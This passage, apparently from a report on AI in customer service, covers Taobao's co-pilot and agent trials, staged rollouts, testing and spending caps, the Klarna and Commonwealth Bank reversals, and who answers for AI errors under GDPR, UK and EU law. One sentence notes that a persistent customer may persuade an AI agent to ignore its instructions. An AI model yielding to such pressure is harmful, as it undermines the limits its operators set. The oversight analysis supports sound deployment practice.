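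Customers rated about 15% of chats in the co-pilot trial and 17% in the agent trial, and those who responded may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Response rates were similar between the groups in both trials, which makes the comparison fairer, but the respondents may still be unrepresentative. Ratings reflect politeness as well as whether the problem was solved. The co-pilot raised ratings without solving more problems, and the agent's unescalated chats got low ratings even though customers came back no more often.

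Repeat contacts, which may seem more objective, miss customers who don't bother to complain again about a $60 kettle and include people who return because they dislike a correct answer. At Taobao, 43% of the chats in the agent trial led to another contact within a week, too many for each to mean that somebody made a mistake. The length of the follow-up also matters. Among the best workers with a co-pilot, repeat contacts within ten minutes clearly rose, but the rise was harder to see over three days, when people also returned for other reasons.

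To find out whether its agent decides correctly, the shop needs random checks like the insurer's, and these must cover customers who never complained.

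## How organisations move from internal pilots to customer-facing systems

Customers report few of an AI's wrong decisions, so a company has to find most of them itself, preferably before the AI talks to customers. Organisations usually move to customer-facing systems in four stages. They begin with a tool that answers employees' questions from internal documents, then give workers a co-pilot to use while dealing with customers. Next, an AI agent handles a narrow set of customer requests under supervision. In the last stage, the agent handles most kinds of request and escalates those it can't resolve.

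### Who notices a mistake at each stage

| Stage | Who can notice an error first | What to test | Evidence that would justify the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff tool on internal documents | The employee who asked | Whether answers match the documents, and whether the tool admits when they don't cover the question | Few wrong answers to real questions, including questions with no answer |
| Co-pilot during customer contact | The worker, if she reads the draft | Workers with and without it, and the drafts by themselves | For some kinds of request, drafts that are right without any editing |
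| Agent for a narrow set of requests, supervised | The customer, unless a supervisor or alarm gets there first | Decisions, handovers and customers' reactions, against a group that people serve | Decisions at least as good as people's, and handovers that work |
| Wider service with escalation | The customer, or nobody | Each new kind of request, busy periods and outages | Results that hold up in continuing checks |

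Suppose the online shop's AI gives the return period as 60 days instead of 30. In the first stage, the worker who asked may well know better. In the second, the mistake turns up in a draft, and she has one chance to catch it before she clicks "send". In the third, the first person to read it is a customer, who has no reason to doubt it and may wait until day 45 to return her kettle. An alarm that listens for frustration won't help, because she is delighted. By the fourth stage, the AI may have told hundreds of people the same thing before anyone at the shop looks into why late returns have gone up. (Whether the shop has to honour what the AI told them is a legal matter.)

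Good results at one stage are only weak evidence that the next will go well. To learn how the AI would perform alone, the organisation has to assess the co-pilot's drafts as they were before workers edited them.

A co-pilot's records show which drafts workers sent unchanged, edited or ignored, but they are an imperfect guide to whether the system is ready to answer customers directly. Workers ignore drafts for many reasons besides poor quality. In Taobao's co-pilot trial, Ni and colleagues found that workers used suggestions less when they had more chats open at once. About 18% of workers with access never used the co-pilot, and about 6% used it in every chat. Those who never used it are unlikely to have received only bad suggestions.

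Over the four weeks of the trial, workers sent a growing share of the drafts unedited, while the share they edited stayed about the same. They may have learned which drafts to trust, or they may have started reading less closely, and the records don't show which. The shop could find out by having someone rate the quality of a random sample of drafts, including the ignored ones, without seeing what the worker did with them.

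### Taobao's route from chatbot to agent

Taobao used a rule-based chatbot to serve customers before it adopted generative AI. The chatbot looked up a customer's orders, offered solutions from a fixed list and passed unresolved problems to a worker. Alibaba added the co-pilot, which it had developed in 2023, at the stage where workers took over from the chatbot. The co-pilot's suggestions appeared in a separate box visible only to workers, who could ignore them and work as before.

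Alibaba finished its trial of the co-pilot on 19 February 2024 and released the co-pilot to all workers the next day. It built the AI agent in May, tested it from 15 to 31 August and released it to all workers on 1 September. Alibaba went from a co-pilot in trials to an agent in general use in a little over seven months.

Alibaba handled much of this carefully. It randomised both trials and limited the agent to standard requests. Wang and colleagues add that a designated worker remained responsible for finishing each of the agent's chats.

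But Alibaba released both systems too soon after their trials to have had complete figures on repeat contacts. In the agent trial, a chat counted as unresolved if the customer came back about the same issue within seven days, so on 1 September Alibaba could not yet know how many customers from the last week of August would come back. The co-pilot's measure took three days, but Alibaba released the co-pilot one day after its trial. The customer ratings, which had dropped sharply for the agent's chats, would have been available sooner.

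The release also gave the co-pilot to workers unlike those who had tested it. The trial participants had all been in the job for less than a year and made up only 15.6% of Taobao's official customer-service workers. The release reached roughly 32,000 others, many of them presumably more experienced. The best-rated workers in the trial had done worse with the co-pilot, so there was some reason to worry that experienced workers would too. Ni and colleagues recommend tailoring the release to workers' skill and giving feedback to strong performers whose work suffers. Alibaba could have released the co-pilot to newer workers first and run a second trial among the rest.

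The September release extended the agent to every worker, but not to every kind of request. In August, the agent had been able to take only 5.8% of chats. At that share, it would handle about 58,000 chats on one of Taobao's busiest days, when customers start up to a million. Despite this large volume, the service still belongs to the third stage because the agent's job remained narrow.

### Testing before customers see anything

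A company can test an AI on its own past cases. A shop, for example, could give it several hundred old refund claims with the outcomes removed and see what it decides. The shop shouldn't treat its recorded decisions as the right answers, because its workers got some of them wrong. Two experienced people could decide each claim afresh and discuss the ones they disagree on. The shop should also hold back some claims from the people building the system, who will otherwise adjust the AI's instructions until it passes those particular cases.

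A larger test can rule out a lower rate of serious mistakes. If the AI makes none in 300 randomly chosen claims, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1% (at a rate of 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%). In a shop that handles 1,000 claims a day, a rate just below 1% would still mean almost ten serious mistakes daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 claims without a serious mistake.

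A random sample of claims will also contain few of the rare cases that do the most damage. If one claim in 100 involves a stolen account, a sample of 300 will include about three. The shop therefore needs a second collection made up of difficult cases, such as stolen accounts, customers who are threatening to sue and photographs that don't match the product. It should score these separately and run both collections again whenever it changes the instructions or its supplier changes the model.

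The shop can also run a trial whose output customers do not see, often called shadow mode. The AI writes a reply to each request as it arrives, but a worker answers the customer as usual, and the shop then compares the two replies. This tests for things old claims won't reveal, such as a broken connection to the order system or a product that went on sale last week.

Shadow mode is limited because the customer is talking to a human worker rather than the AI. An average Taobao chat in the agent trial had about seven rounds of messages. If the AI would have opened by asking for a photograph and the worker asked for the order number, the customer's next message answers the worker's question. The shop can give the AI the real conversation so far and check what it would do next, but it can't see where the AI's own conversation would have gone or how customers would have felt about it. Taobao's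 agent did badly on ratings even when customers didn't come back, and a shadow trial would have missed that.

### A small release with limits on what the AI can do

Eventually, some customers have to talk to the AI. In a limited release, the agent should handle a random share of a defined set of requests, and people should handle the rest. If the agent instead takes the requests where its confidence is highest, the organisation can't tell whether good results are due to the agent's ability or to easier cases.

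Small pilots often can't detect harm that is large enough to matter. Suppose 40% of a company's customers normally come back about the same problem, and the agent would raise that to 42%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise by the usual statistical standard, the company needs about 9,500 chats in each group. With 500 in each, it would reliably detect only a rise of about nine points or more. If a manager reports after two weeks that the agent "made no difference to repeat contacts", the pilot may have been too small to detect a difference. Alibaba could measure fairly subtle effects with under 1% of its workers supervising the agent only because its Taobao marketplace is so big.

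The shop also has to limit what the agent can do. A $100 cap on each refund prevents any single large mistake, but a fault could still lead the agent to pay every claim. At 400 claims a day, that could cost up to $40,000 by the next morning. A second cap on the day's total, set a little above the normal amount, would stop the payments much sooner and alert somebody. The payment software should enforce both caps, because a persistent customer may persuade the AI to ignore an instruction.

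Monitoring has to include chats where everyone seems satisfied. A confident wrong answer that satisfies the customer would trigger neither of Alibaba's escalation algorithms. Random checks can find such errors, but slowly, so the shop should check a larger share of chats in the first weeks and after each change.

### L'Oréal, a bank and a government website

L'Oréal has tools at several stages of deployment. Anthropic, which supplies the model, describes an internal system that lets L'Oréal's employees ask questions about company data in ordinary language, and reports that it is 99.9% accurate, compared with 90% for earlier generative systems. The figure comes from a supplier's success story and concerns data analysis, so it offers little guidance on how well a similar model would handle an angry customer.

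L'Oréal's customer-service advisers use a co-pilot that also carries out steps for them. Giving a customer a discount code used to take an adviser ten minutes and about 15 screens. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), the adviser now types a request and gets the code in about a minute. Across 25 North American brands, the average time to handle a case fell from seven minutes to about two and a half.

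That is a far larger saving than Taobao's co-pilot achieved, probably because advisers had spent most of their time clicking rather than understanding the customer. However, the figure comes from a before-and-after comparison and doesn't show whether advisers resolved more problems. Veiga (2026), in *Customer service shifts toward agentic AI*, quotes the industry analyst Zeus Kerravala, who thinks measures like average handling time matter less than they used to.

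L'Oréal uses an agent to deal directly with shoppers on the YSL Beauty and Kiehl's websites. The agent verifies who they are, looks up their parcel and tells them where it is. L'Oréal allows it only preapproved wording and wants it to resolve 60% of requests about order status. Order tracking is a sensible place to begin because the right answer is already in the tracking system and the agent has very little room to invent a policy. With fixed wording, however, a shopper whose parcel is marked "delivered" but isn't there needs help from a person almost at once.

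L'Oréal's *Agentic Consumer Care* describes its technology as "augmenting the human interaction, not replacing it". That description is fair for the advisers' tool but fits the shoppers' agent less well, because when the agent resolves a request there is no human interaction to augment.

The Singaporean bank DBS introduced generative AI to its customer-service staff before offering a generative chatbot to customers. In late 2023 it began testing an assistant that transcribes calls for staff and finds relevant answers in the bank's documents. It announced a rollout to about 500 staff in 2024 and expected calls to become up to 20% shorter. In 2025 it introduced a generative chatbot called DBS Joy for corporate customers. The staff assistant let the bank find gaps in its documents while employees were still answering customers. The chance to fix such gaps before a chatbot relies on the documents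 is probably the strongest practical reason to start with staff.

The UK's Government Digital Service had less use for a co-pilot, because people normally read the GOV.UK website without talking to an official. It tested GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using the site's pages, first with its own staff and then with 1,000 invited users. In January 2024 it reported that nearly 70% of users found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But it concluded that the answers weren't accurate enough for a site where people look up their tax and benefits, and that some were made up.

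Users can find a wrong answer useful, because someone who asks whether she has to register for a tax usually doesn't know the answer. The service therefore had to have experts check the answers as well as ask users for their opinions. It kept working on the system and, in November 2024, began a larger trial with up to 15,000 business users, who reached the chatbot through links on selected pages. Each trial gave more of the public access, but most visitors still couldn't use the chatbot.

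### What financial regulators ask

A bank also has to satisfy its regulator, and Hong Kong's has been unusually specific about the stages of deployment. In August 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks that their boards and senior managers remain accountable for decisions driven by generative AI. It asked them to define what each customer-facing system is for, validate the model, and keep a human in the loop during the early stage of deployment. It also said banks should disclose their use of generative AI to customers and, as far as practicable, let them opt out or ask a person to step in.

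This rule steers a bank towards a co-pilot, or a closely supervised agent, before anything more independent. It does not specify when the early stage ends. It also relies on human reviewers to catch misleading output, which they often fail to do. A bank that wants to meet the rule's purpose would therefore have to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

Singapore's approach depends more on the system. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that would ask financial institutions to keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. They would then match testing, human oversight and monitoring to the rating. A chatbot that gives branch opening hours would need much less of all three than one that discusses mortgages.

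The UK's Financial Conduct Authority chose to apply its existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI. The most relevant is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. If a chatbot leaves customers worse off, a bank will find it hard to defend the system by pointing out that a human approved the script. In 2025 the regulator also set up AI Live Testing, in which firms try out systems in real conditions with its support. A bank can use this to discuss what counts as a good outcome before it releases a system to thousands of customers.

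### What Klarna reversed

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the usual example of a firm that replaced people with AI and regretted it. The story is partly true, but its details are often wrong.

Klarna gave its workers a co-pilot before it launched an AI assistant for customers in early 2024. The assistant soon handled two-thirds of customer-service chats. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had needed about 3,000 agents and now needed a little over 2,000. Outside firms employed the agents, so Klarna bought less service from those firms. He said that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25% and that the main test was whether the AI made fewer and less severe mistakes than people did. Klarna had also laid off around 800 of its own employees in 2022, none of them in customer service.

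In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that this had led to "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carried the interview. Fortune (2025) reported this as a reversal by a company that had gone too far.

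Siemiatkowski's promise that customers could still speak to a person wasn't new, since he had told CBS a year earlier that they should have that option. The hiring was also smaller than the headlines implied, with only two people working in a pilot of flexible, remote customer service. Klarna hoped such workers would eventually replace the few thousand agents it still outsourced, so the plan was mostly to replace one group of people with another. It expected its own workforce to shrink from about 3,000 to 2,500 within a year. March's (2025) *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* reported that Siemiatkowski clarified his remarks later that month.

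Klarna's AI continued to take on more work, and by November 2025 the company said the AI was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). According to the same article, customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. But the number of active users rose by 32% to 114 million, so the cost per user fell from about 49 cents to 44. The AI may have contributed to this fall, though larger companies often have lower costs per customer anyway.

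Whether quality fell is less clear. Siemiatkowski said it had, but Klarna claimed in its earnings report for the first quarter of 2025 that customer satisfaction had not dropped after it introduced the assistant, and in November the company still rated the AI as equal to human agents. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said customers had complained of generic answers and of an AI that couldn't handle complicated questions. These accounts could all be true if the assistant pleased the many customers with simple questions and failed the few with difficult ones, because an average satisfaction score would barely reflect the second group.

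In a press release in early 2026, Klarna reported that its headcount had fallen by 49% since late 2022 while revenue had grown by 104%, and credited AI. Those figures are weak evidence about customer service, because Klarna's headcount never included its outsourced agents. Klarna has remained committed to AI that deals with customers directly, and in November 2026 it announced another assistant, which shops, books restaurants and arranges returns. This time it started with a waitlist, and EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026) reports that only a small group of early users has access so far.

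### What Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. It attributed 45 of them to a new AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank argued that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reported.

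A drop of 2,000 calls a week could hardly have justified cutting 45 jobs. Forty-five people working 37.5 hours each work about 1,690 hours a week, so each call would have had to take about 50 minutes of paid work. If the calls took ten minutes, the bot saved the work of roughly nine people. The bank may have had other reasons, but this was the one it gave.

The Finance Sector Union disputed even the fall in calls, saying that volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. It took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and said the next hearing was due on 25 August.

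The bank reversed the layoffs in August, shortly before that hearing. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes a spokesperson admitting that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", which meant that the jobs were not redundant. The bank apologised and let the 45 workers keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave.

The bank reversed the redundancies, blaming its assessment of how many people it needed rather than the voice bot. A bot can answer simple calls correctly and still leave staff with the longer, harder ones. Call volumes may also vary from month to month. A few weeks of falling calls can't show how many people the line will need over a year.

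### Keeping a way back

Few customer-service departments have cut as many agents as headlines suggest. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a survey of 275 customer-service leaders by the research firm Gartner. Only 21% said their organisations had reduced the number of human agents because of AI. In those organisations, the average cut was 16.7% over 18 months. If all the organisations surveyed were the same size, that would amount to about 3.5% of their agents.

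Some organisations are already reversing their staff cuts. In the survey, 7% of leaders said they had rehired people after earlier reductions, and another 11% planned to. If all this rehiring was by organisations that had cut staff because of AI, it would involve about a third of them, though some may have cut for other reasons. Gartner predicts that half of the companies that cut service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027. Its analysts advise leaders to test the AI under real operating conditions first and to base any cuts on results they have already seen.

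This advice has a practical reason beyond fairness to the staff. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 chats a day and each of its 20 workers can handle 50. An agent takes over 600 chats, so the shop keeps eight workers. If the agent starts giving wrong answers and the shop switches it off, those eight can handle only 400 chats, and 600 customers have to wait. The shop could instead set the agent's refund limit to zero and have people approve its drafts, but that also requires staff, so a manager will be tempted to leave the faulty agent running.

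A plan for withdrawing an AI agent therefore has to include staff who can take over its work, as well as a way to switch it off. The shop could keep a few extra workers during the first months, train people in other departments to help, or arrange temporary cover with an outside firm. It should test the plan by switching the agent off on an ordinary day. It could also reduce staff by not replacing people who leave, an approach it can stop at any time. Many organisations seem to prefer slower routes like this. In Gartner's survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze and 39% were moving human agents to other parts of the business, while only 20% were using forced reductions. However, a long freeze could leave a department like the bank's loan desk with few people who learned the job without AI.

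### Why pilots stall

Many pilots never reach customers. An IBM survey cited in the Fortune article on Klarna found that only one AI project in four delivered the promised return, and that companies scaled up even fewer. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%.

A pilot can succeed and still have no noticeable effect on profit. Taobao's co-pilot made chats 1.1% shorter. The site received about 400,000 requests a day for help with orders. Chats lasted nearly eight minutes and workers handled two or three at once, so the work took about 2,400 eight-hour shifts a day. If everyone gained as much as the workers in the trial and working time fell in proportion, the co-pilot would save about 26 of those shifts. That is worth having if the co-pilot is cheap to run, but it would be hard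 to distinguish from the normal variation in a year's accounts.

If a co-pilot saves each of 20 workers a quarter of an hour a day, the organisation gains five hours in total, but in pieces too small to let it employ fewer people. It benefits only if the workers use the time to take on more chats or handle the existing ones better.

Other pilots stall for reasons other than the AI itself. At Taobao, procedures limited what workers could offer, and a better model wouldn't have changed them. Workers needed permission to make more exceptions, which a team that runs AI pilots rarely has the authority to give.

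An internal pilot for staff can work from copies of documents, whereas a customer-facing agent that issues refunds needs secure access to orders and payments, a record of what it did and a person on call. A retailer that budgeted only for the pilot will find the customer-facing system more expensive than expected. Many pilots also begin without anyone deciding what result would justify the next stage. When the results are mixed, as they nearly always are, the pilot carries on because nobody has a reason to stop or expand it.

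*The GenAI Divide*, published in July 2025 by Project NANDA, a group at MIT, reported that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for particular tasks, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into use successfully. The best-known claim about generative AI pilots, that 95% of them fail, is a misreading of the 5% figure, which is itself weak. The other 95% includes every organisation that never ran a pilot. By the same figures, one in four organisations that ran a pilot succeeded.

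Even the one-in-four figure is uncertain, because the researchers described their own figures as only directionally accurate. They interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 leaders and read about roughly 300 public projects. They counted a project as successful only if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a modest improvement like Taobao's might not qualify. General-purpose chatbots did much better, with about 40% of organisations adopting them. NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents, the general kind of system the report recommends.

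None of these surveys separates pilots that failed from pilots that succeeded in revealing a problem. Most users liked GOV.UK Chat in its first trial, but the Government Digital Service wasn't willing to release it because it would have given the public wrong answers about their taxes. A survey taken when the trial ended would have counted it as a pilot with no return.

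## Who is answerable when a decision goes wrong

If GOV.UK Chat had gone live and wrongly told a café owner that she didn't need to register for a tax, she might have paid a penalty for not registering. She would then want somebody to be accountable, which could mean explaining how the mistake happened, taking the blame and perhaps losing a bonus or a job, or repaying her.

When a decision goes wrong, explanation, punishment and compensation often come from different parties. An airline can refund a customer without explaining anything, and a hospital can dismiss a nurse while its insurer pays the patient. An accountability gap exists when a decision causes harm and nobody who could have prevented it can fairly or legally be made to answer for it.

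### The responsibility gap

People usually blame a machine's maker or operator for the harm it does because the maker or operator could have foreseen and prevented it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this reasoning fails for machines that learn, because neither the maker nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do and so can't fairly be blamed. He thought society would have to either stop using these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility can't settle who is to blame for what they do.

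The responsibility gap is mainly a risk of the automation model. If a bank's AI refuses a café a loan by itself, the credit manager hasn't opened the file, and the AI's developers have never heard of the café. With a co-pilot, a loan officer has at least had the chance to read the file before she signs the refusal.

But Matthias's gap is narrower than it sounds. The bank can't predict which applications its AI will get wrong, but testing can show it roughly how many. If it releases the AI anyway and gives applicants no way to appeal, it can fairly be blamed for that choice, just as a dog's owner doesn't escape blame because she couldn't tell whom it would bite. It is even easier to decide who should compensate applicants, since the law often makes employers pay for their employees' mistakes even when the managers did nothing wrong.

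*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) makes a stronger claim than Matthias, offering a formal proof that accountability is impossible in groups of people and AI agents under certain conditions. The proof applies only to organisations that meet those conditions, and a company that finds it meets them could reorganise its work so that they no longer hold.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. According to EPIC, a network of ethnographers, this can happen accidentally or intentionally.

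A fatal accident in Arizona shows how the three kinds of accountability can separate. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, with a safety driver behind the wheel. In explaining the crash, federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and that Uber had assessed the risks poorly and done too little to stop its drivers becoming complacent. Uber reached a settlement with the victim's family. Prosecutors decided there was no basis for charging the company but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was the only one convicted. She was partly at fault, so this isn't a pure case of a crumple zone, but she was doing a job that Bainbridge had called close to impossible 35 years before the crash.

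Co-pilots are especially exposed to this problem because an employee's name is on every decision. When an AI agent works without a reviewer, there is no employee nearby to blame. Supervised agents fall in between, and Elish drew on accidents in which people were supervising automation, such as when an airliner crashed after its autopilot disconnected.

Employees may also blame themselves. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which human operators took a disproportionate share of the blame for failures but shared the credit for successes with the rest of the team.

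Adding a reviewer to an automated system can replace the responsibility gap with a moral crumple zone. The bank can blame the reviewer, but if she couldn't have prevented the mistake, the accountability gap remains.

### Whether a human reviewer closes the gap

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on human reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made by algorithms alone, while others told officials to use their own discretion or required "meaningful" human involvement.

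Green argued that people mostly can't oversee government algorithms in the way that policies require, and later experiments on how often reviewers miss errors largely support this view. The policies therefore do little to fix a flawed algorithm. But having a reviewer makes the algorithm look safe, so a government can adopt one that it couldn't otherwise have defended. When the algorithm fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the front-line employee who approved the result.

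He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their reviewers could do the job before the public reviewed and approved the plan. The bank could apply a version of this test to itself. Before it tells applicants that a person checks every refusal, it could plant errors in the AI's drafts and count how many its officers find.

One reply is that oversight works under some conditions, so policymakers should find out which. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept much of Green's criticism but point to cases in which operators caught a system's errors. A participant in *Fault Lines* (2026), a set of interviews about AI in the UK public sector, described another such case. A social worker had Copilot summarise an assessment and, because she read the summary, noticed that it "called out something completely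 different". The participant thought the social worker's client might otherwise have received the wrong care plan.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several reasons to involve a person besides correcting errors, including treating people with dignity, slowing a process down and giving the law somebody to hold liable. A benefits officer who rarely spots the algorithm's mistakes may still be worth having because she listens to claimants. But someone hired to listen needs different training and hours from someone hired to find errors, and a policy that only requires "a human" will often result in someone equipped for neither job. Crootof and colleagues therefore want regulators to set rules for the whole arrangement of people and software.

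If nobody required reviewers, agencies might use the same algorithms without them. Green's argument is strongest where an algorithm is approved because a reviewer was promised, but that is hard to test. His evidence that reviewers struggle is much firmer than his claim about how their presence affects politics.

### What a reviewer needs

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says a reviewer needs information, time, authority and competence, and warns that a nominal approver creates only an illusion of accountability. The loan desk lost much of its competence when its experienced officers retired, and a target of 20 applications a day would leave reviewers too little time.

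Sterz and colleagues draw a similar list of conditions from philosophy. They argue that an effective overseer has the power to change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, controls her own actions and wants to reduce the risk. They add that anyone who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for what happens.

It is fair to blame an officer for missing the AI's mistakes only if she had what she needed to catch them. An employer who withholds this, say by setting an impossible target, has a poor safeguard and can't fairly blame her when it fails. It also matters whether she wants to reduce the risk. If her bonus depends on speed, she may approve too much even when she has everything else she needs.

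*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes setups in which a person only monitors the AI, gives one approval at the end, or works with it throughout. It argues that UK and EU law focuses on only some of these setups and should assign responsibility differently in each, because many failures are outside the person's control. Otherwise, the law could encourage companies to appoint a scapegoat.

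### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. Unless a law authorises the decision and provides its own safeguards, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

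The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole. A company could have an employee click "approve" and say that a person had decided. The German credit agency SCHUFA defended itself even more simply, by saying that it only calculated scores and left the decisions to lenders.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected the defence that a credit agency only supplies a score and the lender makes the decision. A woman who had been refused a loan had asked the German credit agency SCHUFA for information about her score and to erase data she thought was wrong. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges worried that people would otherwise be left unprotected, because the agency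 would deny making a decision and the lender wouldn't have the information to explain the score.

A lender that nearly always follows the score leaves the decision to the software, like a worker who approves every suggestion without reading it. But the ruling doesn't specify how closely a lender has to follow the score for this to apply. A bank looks a lot like SCHUFA's customers if its officers overturn one refusal in 50, but probably not if they overturn one in four.

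In 2025, the same court ruled on a case involving the Austrian arm of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to know which procedures and principles the agency had actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. This standard is demanding for generative AI, which can produce a fluent explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer.

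### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations can now let software make most decisions that significantly affect people, provided they tell those people about the decisions, let them respond, give them access to a human and let them contest the result. Stricter limits still apply when a decision uses sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnicity.

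The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), that explains what it considers meaningful human involvement. A person must review each decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, and have the training to understand the system and the authority to change the outcome. The organisation should record what the reviewer did. Designing the software doesn't count, and neither does checking a sample of its decisions, because the rest get no human involvement.

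Several arrangements that look like human review fail this test. When a recruiter reads the top 40 of 400 applications, no person has reviewed the other 360, so their rejection is probably a solely automated decision. The same goes for a bank that lets an AI refuse loans and has an officer reconsider only the refusals that applicants dispute. The law requires this appeal as one of its safeguards, but it comes too late to make the original decision a human one.

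Random checks and appeals are useful, but they don't turn automation into augmented intelligence, and the organisation still has to follow the rules for automated decisions.

The rules protect individuals, so a café owner who trades under her own name can use them, but one who has set up a company may not be able to. A refusal to refund a $60 kettle probably isn't significant enough for them to apply. The ICO also treats simple rules that a person sets in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, as that person's decision. The shop's 30-day limit would count as a person's decision, but the agent's judgement about whether to make an exception would not.

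The ICO found in its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) that organisations don't yet apply the test consistently. The law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance by the end of 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow (*AI and recruitment*).

### What the EU AI Act asks of reviewers

The EU AI Act goes beyond the GDPR by specifying what developers and employers must do for the person who oversees a "high-risk" system. Such systems include software for recruiting staff and assessing individuals' credit.

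Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months.

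Article 26 of the EU AI Act does not mention time, though its requirement to provide "support" might cover it. An employer could appoint a trained officer with full authority and still give her too little time to check anything properly. Neither Article 26 nor Article 14 requires the employer to measure how many errors she catches, which is the evidence Green wanted before anyone relied on her.

Neither article applies yet. In July 2026 the EU published its first amendments to the Act, which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes as an attempt to reduce the regulatory burden. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

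These duties mainly concern prevention and explanation. They don't determine who should compensate a café owner for a wrongly refused loan. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. But they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not refused loans, so the café owner would have to rely on national law.

### An airline's chatbot and a consultant's report

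A small claim in Canada shows how ordinary law can handle an AI's mistake. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets, flew to Toronto and back, and couldn't get the reduction.

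In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care but carelessly gave him misleading information through its chatbot, and he lost money by reasonably relying on it. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called the argument "a remarkable submission", and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It also held that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay him C$812.02, including interest and fees.

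The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a chatbot from 2022 was probably much simpler than today's generative AI. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. If the online shop's AI tells a customer that she has 60 days to return her kettle, and she reasonably waits until day 45, the shop shouldn't expect to escape responsibility by blaming the AI.

The human decider did no better in a more expensive Australian case. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report reviewed a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, read the published report and found that it credited one of his colleagues with a book she had never written. He went on to find up to 20 errors,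 including a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

Deloitte issued a corrected version of the report in October, in which it disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o. It also agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. It didn't publicly confirm that AI had caused the errors. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

| | Air Canada's chatbot | Deloitte's report |
|---|---|---|
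| Who passed on the error | The chatbot | Deloitte's staff |
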